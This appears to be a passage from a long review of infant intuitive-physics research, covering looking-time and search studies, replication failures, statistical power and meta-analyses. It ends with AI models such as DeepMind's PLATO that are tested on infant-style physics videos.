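Berthier and colleagues found a similar result in 2000 using a ramp behind a screen with four doors. A ball rolled down the ramp and stopped at a barrier. The top of the barrier was visible above the screen, beside the correct door. *Object and event representation in toddlers* (Keen and Shutts, 2007) reports that no two-year-old did better than chance, and only 3 of 16 children aged two and a half did. Children did not solve the task reliably until they were three.

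### Four explanations and their predictions

One explanation is that psychologists have read too much into infants' looking. In Spelke's shelf experiment, as in the rotating-screen experiment, the impossible outcome was also the more familiar one. If infants looked longer because it was familiar, children may not learn that objects are solid until their third year. Hood and colleagues doubt this explanation because other infant studies of solidity have controlled for a preference for the familiar.

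Yuko Munakata and colleagues proposed in 1997 that knowledge comes in degrees. A weak memory of a hidden object might be enough to make an infant look longer, but reaching for the object requires a stronger one. Experience gradually strengthens the memory, so children pass the looking test before the reaching test.

Rachel Keen, who worked on the four-door study, argued in *Representation of Objects and Events* (2003) that differences in task demands may resolve the conflict. A child searching at the four doors has to do much more than an infant watching an event. The child has to keep the ball in mind, notice the barrier, work out which door is beside it and remember that door while reaching.

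Hood and his co-workers favoured the explanation that predicting an outcome is different from judging it afterwards. An infant sees where the object ended up and needs only to notice that this does not fit what came before, much as Meltzoff and Moore (1998) propose. A searching toddler has to work out the location in advance. In another of Spelke's experiments, two-year-olds judged that an object launched off a cliff looked "silly" if it dropped straight down, but chose the straight-down spot when asked where it would land. Haith suspected that infants feel only a vague unease, which Bremner (2021) also considers possible. If so, that feeling would not help a toddler choose which door to open.

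The table shows what two-year-olds should do if each explanation alone were correct.

| Explanation | Watching a possible and an impossible outcome | Searching after seeing where the ball stopped | Predicting the stopping place without a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do not know that objects are solid | No difference | Success | Failure |
| Their memory of the hidden ball is too weak for search | Longer look at the impossible outcome | Some improvement | Some improvement if nothing is hidden |
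| Search adds demands of its own | Longer look at the impossible outcome | Failure | Success |
| Prediction is harder than judging afterwards | Longer look at the impossible outcome | Success | Failure |

### Showing toddlers where the ball stopped

In the most informative experiment, Mash and colleagues in 2003 rolled the ball to the barrier in full view and only then lowered the screen, so the children didn't have to reason about solidity or predict anything. Even so, only 2 of 18 two-year-olds did better than chance, compared with 7 of 18 children aged two and a half. Ignorance of solidity and the difficulty of prediction therefore cannot explain most of the two-year-olds' failure at the doors.

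In another version, the screen was transparent and only the doors were opaque, so children could see the ball pass between doors. Two-year-olds chose the right door on 39% of trials. Records of their eye movements show that they usually succeeded if they kept looking at the door where the ball had disappeared until they opened it, and usually chose another door if they glanced away. Either a weak memory or a demanding task could explain this pattern, and the two are hard to separate here.

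Two-year-olds also made no use of the barrier. They looked at it on only 20% of trials and chose correctly on 25% of those trials, the rate expected from guessing among four doors. Keen and Shutts report that wrapping the barrier in flashing lights, or using a wooden ball that hit it with a loud clunk, raised scores by only a few percentage points. Seeing part of the hidden object did help. Two-year-olds were almost always right when the experimenters rolled a toy car with a pompom on a short antenna and the pompom showed through a small window in the door. When the barrier showed through the window instead, their accuracy fell back to chance. If any cue near the ball strengthened the memory of it, the barrier should have helped too.

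Kloos and Keen (2005) had two-year-olds predict where a ball would stop, without having to search for it, by placing a doll on the ramp where she could "catch" it. After the experimenters tilted the ramp the other way, the children put the doll in the right place on 49% of trials, well above what random placement on a 75-centimetre ramp would produce. With a screen in front of the ramp and four doors to choose from, the figure fell to 32%, not reliably above chance. Keen and Shutts conclude that two-year-olds can predict where the ball will stop if they can see all the parts of the scene. But scores varied widely, with six of the 17 children scoring about 70% or more and the rest 50% or less. The most common mistake was to put the doll on the wrong side of the barrier.

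In 2003 Hood and two co-workers tested whether toddlers who fail the search would pass a looking test by giving the same children both. Children aged two and a half and three looked longer when the doors opened to reveal the ball on the wrong side of the barrier, but the two-and-a-half-year-olds then failed to find it by searching. Keen and Shutts call this a clear dissociation but admit that the design was flawed, because the ball always rolled from the same direction. Its impossible position was therefore also new, which could also explain the longer looking.

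Mash and colleagues corrected this in 2006 and tested two-year-olds. A puppet opened one door and found no ball, and then the screen lifted to show where the ball was. Children looked longer at the empty space when the puppet had opened the correct door, which suggests that they expected the ball there. But the puppet had found the ball beside the barrier on ten other trials, so the children may have learned during the session where to expect it. When the screen lifted, which is the measure researchers use with infants, they looked no longer at a ball beyond the barrier than at one in front of it. Keen and Shutts suggest that the empty doorway had already shown children that the ball wasn't where they expected it. This is possible, but they offer no separate test of it. The evidence that two-year-olds pass the infant test while failing the search is weaker than the usual account of the conflict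 implies.

### Why failure and success are both ambiguous

A simple calculation shows how little a search score reveals about knowledge. Suppose that children choose the right door whenever they still have it in mind, and otherwise guess among all four. If s is the share of trials on which they still have it in mind, then

share correct = s + (1 − s)/4

With the transparent screen, the share of correct searches was 0.39, so s is (0.39 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.19. But s is the product of how often the child knows where the ball stopped and how often that knowledge lasts until the hand reaches the door. Children would get about the same score if they always knew the place but lost that knowledge four times in five, or if they knew it only one time in five and never lost it.

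Children might be able to use an expectation about solid objects to judge what has happened but not to decide what to do. A failed search therefore does not refute the claim that toddlers know about solid objects, and longer looking does not establish that infants have general knowledge of solidity. Researchers over-attribute knowledge when they find one of these abilities and give it a name that covers both. Researchers who test AI models must also choose what to call the ability they find, because they ask some models to judge events and others to generate them.

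Hood and his co-workers also consider a more radical response, which is to stop asking when a child "has" a piece of knowledge and describe only what children do in each situation. This avoids crediting children with knowledge they may not have, but it doesn't explain why some changes to the task help and others do not. The pompom and the barrier were visible through the same window, yet the results differed, which suggests something specific about how toddlers keep track of objects.

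### Pupils, glances and reaching

If looking and searching give conflicting results, other measures might resolve the conflict. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) argue in *Great expectations* that they already have. Replying to Markus Paulus's call to abandon violation of expectation, they point out that infants also reach for hidden objects, explore objects that behave strangely and show brain activity linked to error detection when an addition comes out wrong. In one study by Téglás and Bonatti, infants looked ahead along an object's most probable hidden path and then looked longer if it took another, which counts against the idea that infants only judge events afterwards. Stahl and Kibbe also object that critics invent a separate lean explanation for each experiment, when a single rich one would cover them all. This is a good argument where the measures agree, but sometimes they give different results.

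Pupils widen with mental effort as well as in dim light, and infants cannot widen them deliberately. Pätzold and Liszkowski (2020), in *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded*, showed infants an animated toy that moved into a doorway and either stopped there or carried on out of sight. A door then closed for two seconds and opened to show either the toy or an empty doorway. As in an IntPhys set, the study paired every beginning with every ending, so the empty doorway looked the same whether or not the toy should have been in it.

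The pupils of 19 infants aged 18 months were larger when the toy should have been there (p = 0.005), but those of 28 ten-month-olds were not. The difference between the two ages was not significant (p = 0.07), so the experiment does not firmly establish that this response changes between 10 and 18 months. In 2012, Sirois and Jackson had also found no sign of a response to the violation in ten-month-olds' pupils with the rotating screen, though they tested no older group to show that their method could detect such a response.

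This negative result is hard to reconcile with other experimenters' finding that infants of five or six months reach for objects in the dark, where they cannot see them. In this case, infants show the ability through action at a younger age than on a measure that requires no action, the reverse of the pattern with toddlers. Pätzold and Liszkowski suggest that young infants keep a hidden object in mind only when it matters to them, for instance because they are about to grasp it. They also acknowledge that ten-month-olds may have an ability that their task failed to reveal. Infants reaching in the dark do not have to lift covers or choose between doors, so the reaching studies do not settle what infants know about barriers either.

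In Dunn and Bremner's toy-switching experiment, how often infants turned to a parent seems to distinguish a violation from novelty. Dunn and Bremner also describe an earlier study by Walden and colleagues that used sums with puppets. Six- and nine-month-olds looked longer and turned to their parent more often when the number of puppets was wrong. This agreement between the two measures only weakly supports a rich interpretation, because critics had already objected that the wrong totals were also more familiar to the infants. A preference for the familiar could have affected both measures.

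### What infants do with an object that broke the rules

If infants responded differently depending on which rule an object broke, their response would be harder to explain as a vague sense of oddness. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, tested for such differences in 110 infants aged 11 months. Some saw a toy appear to roll through a wall, vanish from behind one screen and turn up behind another, or stay in mid-air after the experimenter pushed it off an edge. Others saw matched events in which the toy behaved normally.

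In the learning experiments, the experimenter then made the toy squeak or make another sound. Infants later connected the sound with the toy only if they had seen the toy in an impossible event. They did not learn about a different toy introduced after the impossible event, so general excitement probably does not explain the learning. In the exploration experiment, 40 infants had a minute to play with the toy they had just watched and a new one. Those who had seen an impossible event preferred the toy involved in it (p = 0.027), while the others had no reliable preference.

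The infants also handled the toy differently depending on which event they had seen. Compared with infants who had seen the normal event, those who had seen the toy pass through a wall banged it more than they dropped it (p = 0.029). Those who had seen the toy float showed the opposite tendency, just short of significance (p = 0.056). Each of these groups had ten infants. Stahl told Smithsonian Magazine that the babies were testing hypotheses "like scientists do all the time". A simpler explanation is that the infants were trying to repeat the odd event they had seen.

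In Stahl and Feigenson's study, infants explored differently after violations than after normal outcomes, but they looked about equally at both. Stahl and Feigenson showed every infant the outcome for only ten seconds, so that longer exposure could not explain any later effect. When a later study from the same laboratory measured looking over ten seconds, infants looked longer at the violation, for 7.2 seconds compared with 5.2. Looking time and exploration can evidently give different results, even in similar experiments with infants of the same age.

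That later study, *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations* (Perez and Feigenson, 2022), repeated the wall event with 46 infants and again found more exploration after a violation. In a 30-second play period, infants who had seen the toy apparently pass through the wall spent 3.8 seconds longer with it than with a new toy. Those who had seen it stop showed almost no preference (0.1 seconds). Perez and Feigenson then showed 20 other infants the same violation, but turned the wall round afterwards to reveal a large hole. The preference disappeared, and these infants spent 1.6 seconds less with the toy that had gone through the wall than with the new one. In a repeat with 20 more infants, the preference was again close to zero, though the difference from the infants who saw a solid wall was only marginally significant.

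A familiarity preference is an unlikely explanation, because infants saw the toy end up in the same place whether or not the wall had a hole. The hole could still have distracted them from what they had just seen, but they looked at the wall for about as long with the hole as without it, and those who looked longest at the hole afterwards showed the least interest in the toy. No such relation appeared with the solid wall. The main weakness is that Perez and Feigenson compared infants from separate experiments instead of assigning them at random to a solid wall or one with a hole.

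Evidence from other laboratories is less direct. Sim and Xu found in 2017 that 13-month-olds explored a box more after someone had drawn an improbable sample of balls from it, which extends the effect to events that are unlikely rather than impossible. Lab for Child Development's *Surprise-Induced Learning*, a list of papers from Feigenson's laboratory, includes a 2025 study by Cao and colleagues in which violations of social expectations also improved infants' learning. Less evidence supports the difference between banging and dropping. Perez and Feigenson's result favours the search for an explanation, because an infant who only wants to repeat a trick has no obvious reason to lose interest on seeing the hole. But their experiment used only the wall event, not the floating toy, so it could not show whether infants match their actions to the rule that was broken.

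## What happened when infant studies were repeated

The disputes over the rotating screen and the four doors are about how to interpret a longer look or a wrong search. They matter only if other researchers can replicate the results, and most findings about objects have been repeated too few times to tell. The best record of repetition is for an experiment in which five-month-olds seemed to do arithmetic.

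### One doll plus one doll

In *Addition and Subtraction by Human Infants* (1992), Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a doll. A screen rose to hide it, and a hand carried a second doll behind the screen and came back empty. The screen then dropped to reveal either two dolls or, if an assistant had secretly removed one, a single doll. The infants looked longer at the single doll. Infants in another group began with two dolls, saw a hand take one away, and looked longer when two remained. A preference for one doll or for two cannot explain both results, because the impossible ending for one group was the possible ending for the other.

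Wynn concluded that infants can add and subtract small numbers. A simpler explanation is that infants keep a mental record of each object that goes behind the screen and notice when one is missing or extra, which requires no idea of number. An even simpler explanation is that infants look longer at what is familiar. Each addition trial began with one doll on the stage and each subtraction trial with two, so the impossible ending always showed the number of dolls that the infants had seen first.

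The table shows which ending infants should look at longer if each explanation alone were correct.

| Event | Endings shown | Adding and subtracting | Tracking individual objects | Familiarity preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 − 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 + 1 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 3 | Equal |
| 5 + 5 | 5 or 10 | 5 | Equal | 5 |

Wynn also ran the version in the third row, and the infants looked longer at three dolls. Familiarity alone does not explain this, although three dolls also give an infant more to look at. In 2004, Koleen McCrink and Wynn tested nine-month-olds on the sum in the last row, and the infants looked longer at the wrong total. Since infants can usually keep track of only about three objects, this result favours a sense of number over object tracking, but the wrong total was again the number they had seen first.

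Other experiments support the object-tracking explanation for the small sums. When Tony Simon and colleagues repeated Wynn's experiment in 1995, five-month-olds looked longer at the wrong number of dolls but not when one doll had been swapped for a different one. Claudia Uller and colleagues found in 1999 that infants did better when the first doll was on the stage before the screen went up than when both dolls were placed behind the raised screen. The sum is the same either way, so the order should not matter to an infant who is adding.

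Wakeley, Rivera and Langer (2000), in *Can Young Infants Add and Subtract?*, could not reproduce the original result. In their three experiments, infants had no consistent preference for wrong answers. Wynn replied that other laboratories had found the effect, and that Wakeley and colleagues might have lost the infants' attention because a computer started each event, rather than an experimenter who could see where the infant was looking. The second point is sensible, but Wynn's reply did not include an experiment to test it.

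Leslie Cohen and Kathryn Marks accepted that the looking pattern was real but disputed its cause. In *How infants process addition and subtraction events* (2002), they showed infants endings with zero to three objects. Infants tended to look longer at the number they had seen at the start and at displays with more objects. Together, these two tendencies can account for all of Wynn's original results, including the long looks at three dolls. Wynn answered that perceptual preferences could not explain the wider set of findings. The dispute is hard to settle by reinterpreting the results, because an explanation based on two preferences of variable strength will fit many patterns of looking.

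*Babies and Math* (Christodoulou, Lac and Moore, 2017), a meta-analysis of 12 studies with 26 separate samples and 550 infants, found that infants looked longer at the wrong answer on average. The standardized effect was d = 0.34, about a third of a standard deviation. Five checks for publication bias, the tendency for null results to stay unpublished, gave mixed results. Christodoulou and colleagues judged that some bias was likely but that the effect would remain positive without it. So infants probably do look longer at the wrong answer. But a familiarity preference would produce the same average, and none of the ten study features they examined reliably predicted the size of the effect.

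### How two honest experiments can disagree

An effect of this size also makes the failure of Wakeley and colleagues less surprising. The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Suppose that d is the average difference between an infant's two looking times, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The number of infants needed for 80% power is then approximately

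n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / d)²

The figure 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.05), and 0.84 is the extra margin that gives an 80% chance of passing it. With d = 0.34, n is about 68. The samples in the meta-analysis averaged 21 infants. An experiment of that size would detect the effect only about one time in three. If two laboratories each tested 21 infants, then nearly half the time only one would find a significant result, even if both did everything right.

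Low power also inflates the effects that reach significance. With 21 infants, a difference must be at least about 0.43 standard deviations to be significant, which is at least a quarter above the true value in this example. A researcher who uses the published effect to choose the sample size for a repetition will therefore test too few infants, and the repetition is likely to fail.

### Helpers and hinderers

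The largest replications in infant research test how infants understand people and characters, not physical events. Some of them measure reaching or anticipatory glances instead of how long an infant looks at an outcome. Their results are therefore not direct evidence for or against intuitive physics in infants, but they show what can happen when a famous finding from a small sample is retested.

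In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. A second shape pushed the climber up, and a third pushed it down. Given a choice between the two pushers, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the one that had helped the climber. Hamlin and her colleagues concluded that infants judge others by how they treat third parties.

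Damian Scarf and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012). The climber bounced at the top of the hill after the helper's push, and infants might have liked the bouncing itself. When Scarf's group made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, after the hinderer's push, infants preferred the hinderer. When it bounced in both places, infants had no preference. Hamlin's group objected that the climber's eyes in Scarf's version did not point uphill, so infants might not have understood that it was trying to climb. Hamlin tested this and reported in 2015 that infants preferred the helper when the eyes pointed uphill but not when they moved freely. This objection is stronger than Wynn's reply about attention because it has experimental support.

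In a much larger test, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues combined data from 37 laboratories. They tested 1,018 infants and analysed data from 567, who were between five and a half and ten and a half months old. In the social version, 49.3% of infants chose the helper. In a comparison version, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.9% chose the character that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50% or from the other.

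Luck alone poorly explains why the 2007 result was so different. If infants had chosen at random, at least 26 of 28 would have picked the helper in only about one of every 660,000 experiments. Something about the procedure, the infants or the handling of the data must have differed. For instance, the 37 laboratories showed recorded videos, while Hamlin's infants watched a live show. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later or does not exist. Their result does not show what caused the original one, or that Scarf's bouncing explanation was right.

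### Where toddlers look before someone acts

Research on false beliefs went through a similar reversal. A person who did not see an object move will look for it in the old place. To predict this, a child must keep track of what the person believes as well as where the object is. Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported in 2007 that two-year-olds make such predictions. They recorded anticipatory looking, which is where a child looks before the person acts.

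In their video, an actor sat behind a panel with two windows, each above a box. A puppet hid a ball in one box, the windows lit up as a sound played, and the actor reached through the window above the ball. After two such trials, the actor turned away while the puppet took the ball out of the scene. The actor should have believed the ball was in the right-hand box in one condition and the left-hand box in the other. Most of the 20 toddlers in the analysis looked first towards the side matching this belief.

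Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated the study in Copenhagen and Budapest with the original videos. The team, which included Southgate and Csibra, tested 160 toddlers and analysed 49 after applying exclusion rules set in advance. Only 22 of the 49 (45%) looked first to the correct side, about what guessing would produce.

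In the second practice trial, before the critical one, the actor had a true belief, so a child needed only to expect the actor to reach for the ball. Of the 90 toddlers who had watched properly, 49 (54%) looked to the right place. The test did not reliably get toddlers to predict anything, and Kampis and colleagues concluded that it could not measure whether they predict actions from false beliefs. In the 2007 study, 20 of 31 toddlers looked to the right place on this trial, and guessing would produce a result at least that far from half about 15% of the time.

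Southgate's rule was to analyse only children who looked to the correct side, which was the right, on that practice trial, reasoning that these children were making predictions. But if most children were looking around at random, the rule selected those who happened to look to the right. When Kampis and colleagues also examined the excluded toddlers, they found that children tended to look to the same side in both trials. A habit of looking right raises scores when the correct answer is on the right and lowers them when it is on the left. The original study included both conditions, so this habit could not have produced its result by itself, but chance might have, because the sample was only 20 children.

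Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave the same 66 two-year-olds four kinds of false-belief test. The anticipatory-looking result did not replicate, and neither did a result based on how children communicate with an adult. Violation of expectation, measured by looking time and pupil size, did better. Both measures responded to outcomes that conflicted with the actor's belief, but the response depended on the order in which children saw the outcomes. Scores on the different tests were not systematically related, which is a problem for anyone who treats the tests as measures of one ability.

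ManyBabies 2, the large collaborative project on this topic, chose a simpler distinction. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) examines whether 18- to 27-month-olds and adults look ahead differently depending on whether an actor knows where something is. Ignorance is not the same as a false belief, so the project can show whether anticipatory looking is a usable measure but cannot re-establish the 2007 finding.

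### When the ability exists and the replication fails

Kampis and colleagues argue that their result is not evidence against an early understanding of belief, because a test in which toddlers do not anticipate an ordinary reach cannot show whether they understand a mistaken one. They also cite an experiment by Wang and Leslie in which adults did not look to the correct place in a version of the task where the object moved from one location to the other. Adults can work out where a mistaken person will search, so their eye movements must have failed to reveal their prediction.

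The videos may also have become dated. Kampis and colleagues excluded 34% of toddlers for inattention, compared with 6% in the 2007 study, though the two studies measured attention differently. They also replaced the telephone ring with a bell because toddlers in 2019 might not recognize the old sound.

Kulke, Wuebker and Rakoczy (2019) consider the more general possibility that an early grasp of belief is real but hard to detect. They point to research on apes, where after decades of negative results, a study using more engaging scenes found that chimpanzees showed some ability to track beliefs. The same argument would apply to young infants' knowledge of objects.

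A defender of the original claim could use such reasons to dismiss any failed replication, so the reasons need to be checked. One check is whether participants who certainly have the ability pass the test, which the adults did not. Another is whether the infants did the simpler thing that the test takes for granted. Kampis and colleagues reported that theirs did not, so their null result is evidence about the test rather than the ability. If a test passes both checks and infants still show no effect, the original claim is in doubt. A positive result from a test that fails these checks is not good evidence for the ability either. Kampis and colleagues accept this, and say that nobody should keep citing the 2007 study as evidence of false-belief understanding at that age.

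### Choices made after seeing the data

Small samples do more harm when researchers can decide how to analyse them after seeing the results. Suppose infants have no preference, and a researcher tests 16 of them, checks for significance, and, if there is none, tests eight more and checks again. Each check has a 5% chance of a false positive, but the overall chance of getting one is nearly 8%, and more checks raise it further.

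Exclusions give researchers similar freedom. Infants cry, fall asleep and look away, so researchers have to exclude some of them, and there is no exact rule for how much fussing is too much. Southgate and her co-workers tested 36 toddlers to obtain a sample of 20, and Lucca and colleagues lost almost half of their sample. Such losses are harmless if they are unrelated to the result. But a researcher who decides on borderline cases after seeing the looking times can produce an effect without intending to deceive. An AI laboratory can do the same by reporting the best of several training runs.

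Researchers also have to choose the time window for the analysis. When Kampis and colleagues went back to Southgate's videos, they found that the period between the signal and the actor's reach was 2.75 seconds, not 1.75 as the original article had reported. They used the longer period, repeated the analysis with the shorter one, and reached the same conclusion. Because they had registered their plan in advance, readers can see that they did not pick the window to suit the answer.

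Unlike most psychologists, infant researchers can also explain a difference in either direction, as a novelty preference or a familiarity preference. Under the usual two-sided test, a researcher who commits to one direction has a 2.5% chance of a false positive in that direction, and one who accepts either has a 5% chance. The ManyBabies 5 Team notes that most areas of infant research contain preferences in both directions, with no clear reason for the difference, and that researchers have little agreement on when to predict each.

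### Seventy-six studies taken together

Reviews that pick out examples cannot show whether these problems make infants' longer looks at impossible events mostly noise, and Margoni and colleagues state that theirs describes only a few findings, to illustrate points about the method. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) instead gathered 76 studies with 1,899 infants aged three to 12 months, from 28 published papers and five unpublished ones, in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*. The studies tested expectations about objects, such as that they are solid, and about agents, such as that people take efficient routes to their goals.

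They calculated two effects from the same three looking times in each study:

novelty effect = first expected event − last habituation or familiarization trial

violation effect = first unexpected event − first expected event

The expected event always contained some visual change, such as a ball rolling along a new path, but nothing surprising. The novelty effect therefore measures how much infants respond to visual change alone, and the violation effect measures how much longer they look when the event also breaks a rule. Kunin and colleagues included a study only if its expected event was at least as visually new as its unexpected one, so novelty alone should not make infants look longer at the unexpected event.

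Infants looked 1.7 seconds longer at the visual change, a standardized effect of 0.24, and another 2.1 seconds longer at the violation, an effect of 0.29. Both effects were clearly above zero and did not differ reliably in size. Infants looked about 25% longer at the unexpected event than at the expected one. The violation effect was positive in 62 of the 76 studies. Kunin and colleagues also looked for but did not find the split some critics would expect, between studies where infants looked longer at violations and studies where they had the opposite preference.

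Publication bias may account for part of the violation effect. Egger's test checks for an excess of large effects among the less precise studies, a pattern that appears when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The violation effect showed this pattern but the novelty effect did not, which makes sense because these researchers were not trying to publish novelty effects. A second test, for an excess of significant results, found no bias in either effect. Two standard corrections reduced the violation effect to 0.17 and 0.23, both still above zero.

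Kunin and colleagues then tested whether the same things predict both effects. If infants look longer at a violation only because it is a visual change, whatever increases one effect should increase the other. But the novelty effect was larger in studies that used habituation than in those with a fixed number of familiarization trials, while the violation effect was about the same in both. Studies of older infants found smaller violation effects, but age made no reliable difference to the novelty effect. Researchers may set harder tasks for older infants, so this does not show that surprise fades with age. The violation effect was about as large for objects as for agents.

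Data from individual infants followed the same pattern, and Kunin and colleagues regard this as their strongest evidence that the two responses are distinct. Infants who habituated faster had larger novelty effects but not larger violation effects. Part of this difference follows from how the effects are calculated, because a shorter look in the last habituation trial increases the novelty effect but is not used to calculate the violation effect. Suppose one infant looks for 4 seconds in the last habituation trial, 8 at the expected event and 10 at the unexpected one, and another looks for 8, 8 and 10. The first infant has habituated further and has a novelty effect of 4 seconds instead of 0, but both infants responded identically at test, with a violation effect of 2 seconds.

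A familiarity preference is unlikely to be the general cause of infants' long looks at violations. If such a preference caused the long looks, as critics suggest for the rotating screen, infants who habituate slowly should show the largest violation effect. Across 499 infants in habituation studies, the number of trials an infant needed to habituate was not significantly related to the size of the effect (p = 0.75). Among another 603 infants who saw a fixed number of trials, the effect did not differ significantly between those whose looking had fallen by half and those whose looking had not (p = 0.91). The effect was also no larger in studies where the unexpected event looked more like the earlier trials than the expected event did.

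It may still be the cause in particular experiments, including the famous ones. The earliest studies in the collection date from 2005, so it does not include the rotating-screen experiments or Wynn's experiments with dolls. The search found the papers by Bogartz and by Schilling in which infants preferred familiar screen rotations, but these did not report the figures that the analysis required. Judging by their titles, only about a dozen of the 76 studies concern the behaviour of objects. The analysis compares types of novelty, so it cannot detect displays that catch the eye for other reasons, such as greater movement or a box in mid-air.

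The average effect could also be above zero if a good number of the individual findings were false positives. Kunin and colleagues did not try to sort true effects from false ones, and say that their collection may contain both. The average study had 25 infants. If an infant's looks at the two events correlate at about 0.5, the earlier formula applies, and a study needs about 94 infants for 80% power to detect an effect of 0.29, or about 285 to detect the lowest corrected estimate, 0.17. Shari Liu, a member of the team, described the project in OneNeuro's *Babies' long looks* (2024) as an alternative to a series of "one-off" studies. The project gives good grounds for trusting that infants respond to violations in general, but much weaker grounds for trusting any one experiment of the usual size.

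### The missing replication of a physical finding

No group of laboratories appears to have jointly repeated a core finding about objects, such as the rotating screen, the ball and the shelf or the box in mid-air. ManyBabies, the network behind the large social studies, lists eight main experimental projects, and none of them tests intuitive physics. The closest attempts come from single teams. The collection assembled by Kunin and colleagues includes unpublished online repetitions of experiments on solidity and support, which tested 80 infants in total, and a repetition of a 1992 study of how objects move on slopes. These help, but a joint study could separate the effect of the event shown to infants from the effect of one laboratory's practices, and could include enough infants to make a null result meaningful.

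ManyBabies 5, the large test of Hunter and Ames's curve, comes closest to addressing the question behind the older disputes. The ManyBabies 5 Team planned to recruit at least 1,280 infants aged three to 15 months from about 40 laboratories. Under the plan, each infant sees 12 trials, which first familiarize the infant with a picture of an invented creature or a geometric pattern and then show it with a new one. The pictures differ in complexity. Most laboratories let each infant look for a set total time before the test, so that slow and fast lookers have the same exposure.

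The ManyBabies 5 Team originally planned to finish collecting data in June 2024 and to complete the manuscript by that December. The team later had a listing at Lancaster University that ran from May 2025 to August 2026, and no results seem to have appeared yet. If the study confirms the predicted curve, researchers will know before an experiment which preference to expect at a given age and exposure. The study will not show what infants know about objects, because none of its displays breaks a physical rule.

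## PLATO and InfLevel, two AI studies of 2022 modelled on infant experiments

Researchers know most of what an AI model has seen and what was built into it, because they choose its training videos and design its parts. Nobody can list everything a five-month-old has seen, or say for certain what the child could do at birth. Two studies from 2022 show why this information matters. PLATO, a model from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, passed tests of five physical concepts taken from infant research. Ten video-processing networks scored at or near chance on InfLevel, a benchmark that AI researchers built with developmental psychologists. These results do not contradict each other, because the models in the two studies started with such different advantages. Neither result describes current AI, since far stronger video models have appeared since 2022.

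### A network that starts with objects

*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) presents PLATO, a model whose design is based on a theory about infants. According to the theory, infants divide what they see into separate objects, keep track of each one and work out how the objects affect one another. PLATO has a component for each of these steps.

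The model receives each video frame with a set of masks showing which pixels belong to each object. The masks come directly from the simulator that made the video. A perception network compresses the visible part of each object into an object code of 16 numbers, from which it can redraw the object. Some of these numbers turned out to correspond to properties such as height, width and position, although nobody had labelled them.

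A second network, the predictor, takes the object codes from all the frames so far and predicts the codes for the next frame. It has a separate memory for each object and calculates how the objects influence one another. The masks stay in the same order throughout a video, so when a ball comes out from behind a pillar, its code goes to the memory that already holds the ball's history, and the predictor does not have to identify it as the same ball.

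Both networks learned from 300,000 two-second videos of simulated blocks and balls that roll, collide, fall into containers or disappear behind a curtain. Each video combines two to four such events at random, and none shows the events used in the tests. The perception network learned first, from single frames, and stayed fixed while the predictor learned.

For each concept, Piloto and colleagues made 5,000 sets of two possible and two impossible videos. As in IntPhys, the two kinds contain the same frames, but here they also contain the same pairs of neighbouring frames. A network that has learned only that each moment resembles the last therefore cannot pass. The size of the effect in each set is

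relative surprise = (I − P) / (I + P)

where I is the model's total prediction error on the two impossible videos and P is its total error on the two possible ones. As with the pair score, a result above zero counts as correct and chance is 50%. The last column below gives the accuracy of the strongest comparison model without object codes.

| Concept | Example of an impossible event | PLATO's relative surprise | PLATO's accuracy | Accuracy without object codes |
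|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | A ball passes behind two pillars without appearing in the gap | 0.044 | 89% | 71% |
| Directional inertia | A ball hits a block at an angle and rolls back the way it came | 0.017 | 73% | 69% |
| Solidity | A block drops through the bottom of a container and the floor | 0.009 | 72% | 50% |
| Object persistence | A plank falls on an object and ends up flat on the floor | 0.034 | 68% | 51% |
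| Unchangeableness | Objects swap places behind a curtain | 0.007 | 66% | 49% |

These are averages over five training runs. PLATO did reliably better than chance on every concept, which DeepMind counts as passing, but it got about a third of the sets wrong on object persistence and unchangeableness. A relative surprise of 0.044 means PLATO's error was about 9% larger on the impossible videos, and 0.007 means about 1.4%. Piloto and colleagues also note that the objects behind the curtain could have moved by themselves. In that case, the test would concern how inert objects behave rather than whether objects keep their features.

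### Were the object codes responsible?

The comparison model compresses the whole scene into one code of 128 numbers, the same total as PLATO's eight object codes. Its predictor has about four million more parameters than PLATO's, but the model scored reliably above chance only on continuity. It averaged 69% on directional inertia, but its scores varied so much between training runs that the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.065). Piloto and colleagues conclude that representing a scene as objects greatly helps a network to learn intuitive physics.

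That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison changes two things at once. The model without object codes also received no information from the masks, so it had to find the objects itself and represent them less conveniently. Piloto and colleagues reply that networks without object codes failed in the IntPhys study even when trained with masks. They also tested a version of PLATO with an untrained predictor, which received the same masks and object codes as the full model. It showed no sign of surprise at the impossible videos, so the masks alone cannot explain PLATO's success. A stricter comparison would give the same masks to a network without object codes and run it on these tests.

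In preliminary runs, Piloto and colleagues trained models with and without object codes on videos that looked much more like the tests, and the gap in performance narrowed considerably. They suspect that object codes keep a network from learning the particulars of its training videos, which helps it apply what it learns to new events. If so, a network without object codes might also do well with enough varied training.

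### Twenty-eight hours of video

Infants respond to some violations of physical principles at two and a half months, so Piloto and colleagues tested how little training PLATO needed. The full training set contains about seven days of video. When the predictor learned from only 50,000 videos, or 28 hours, accuracy averaged 75% across the five concepts, about the same as with the full set.

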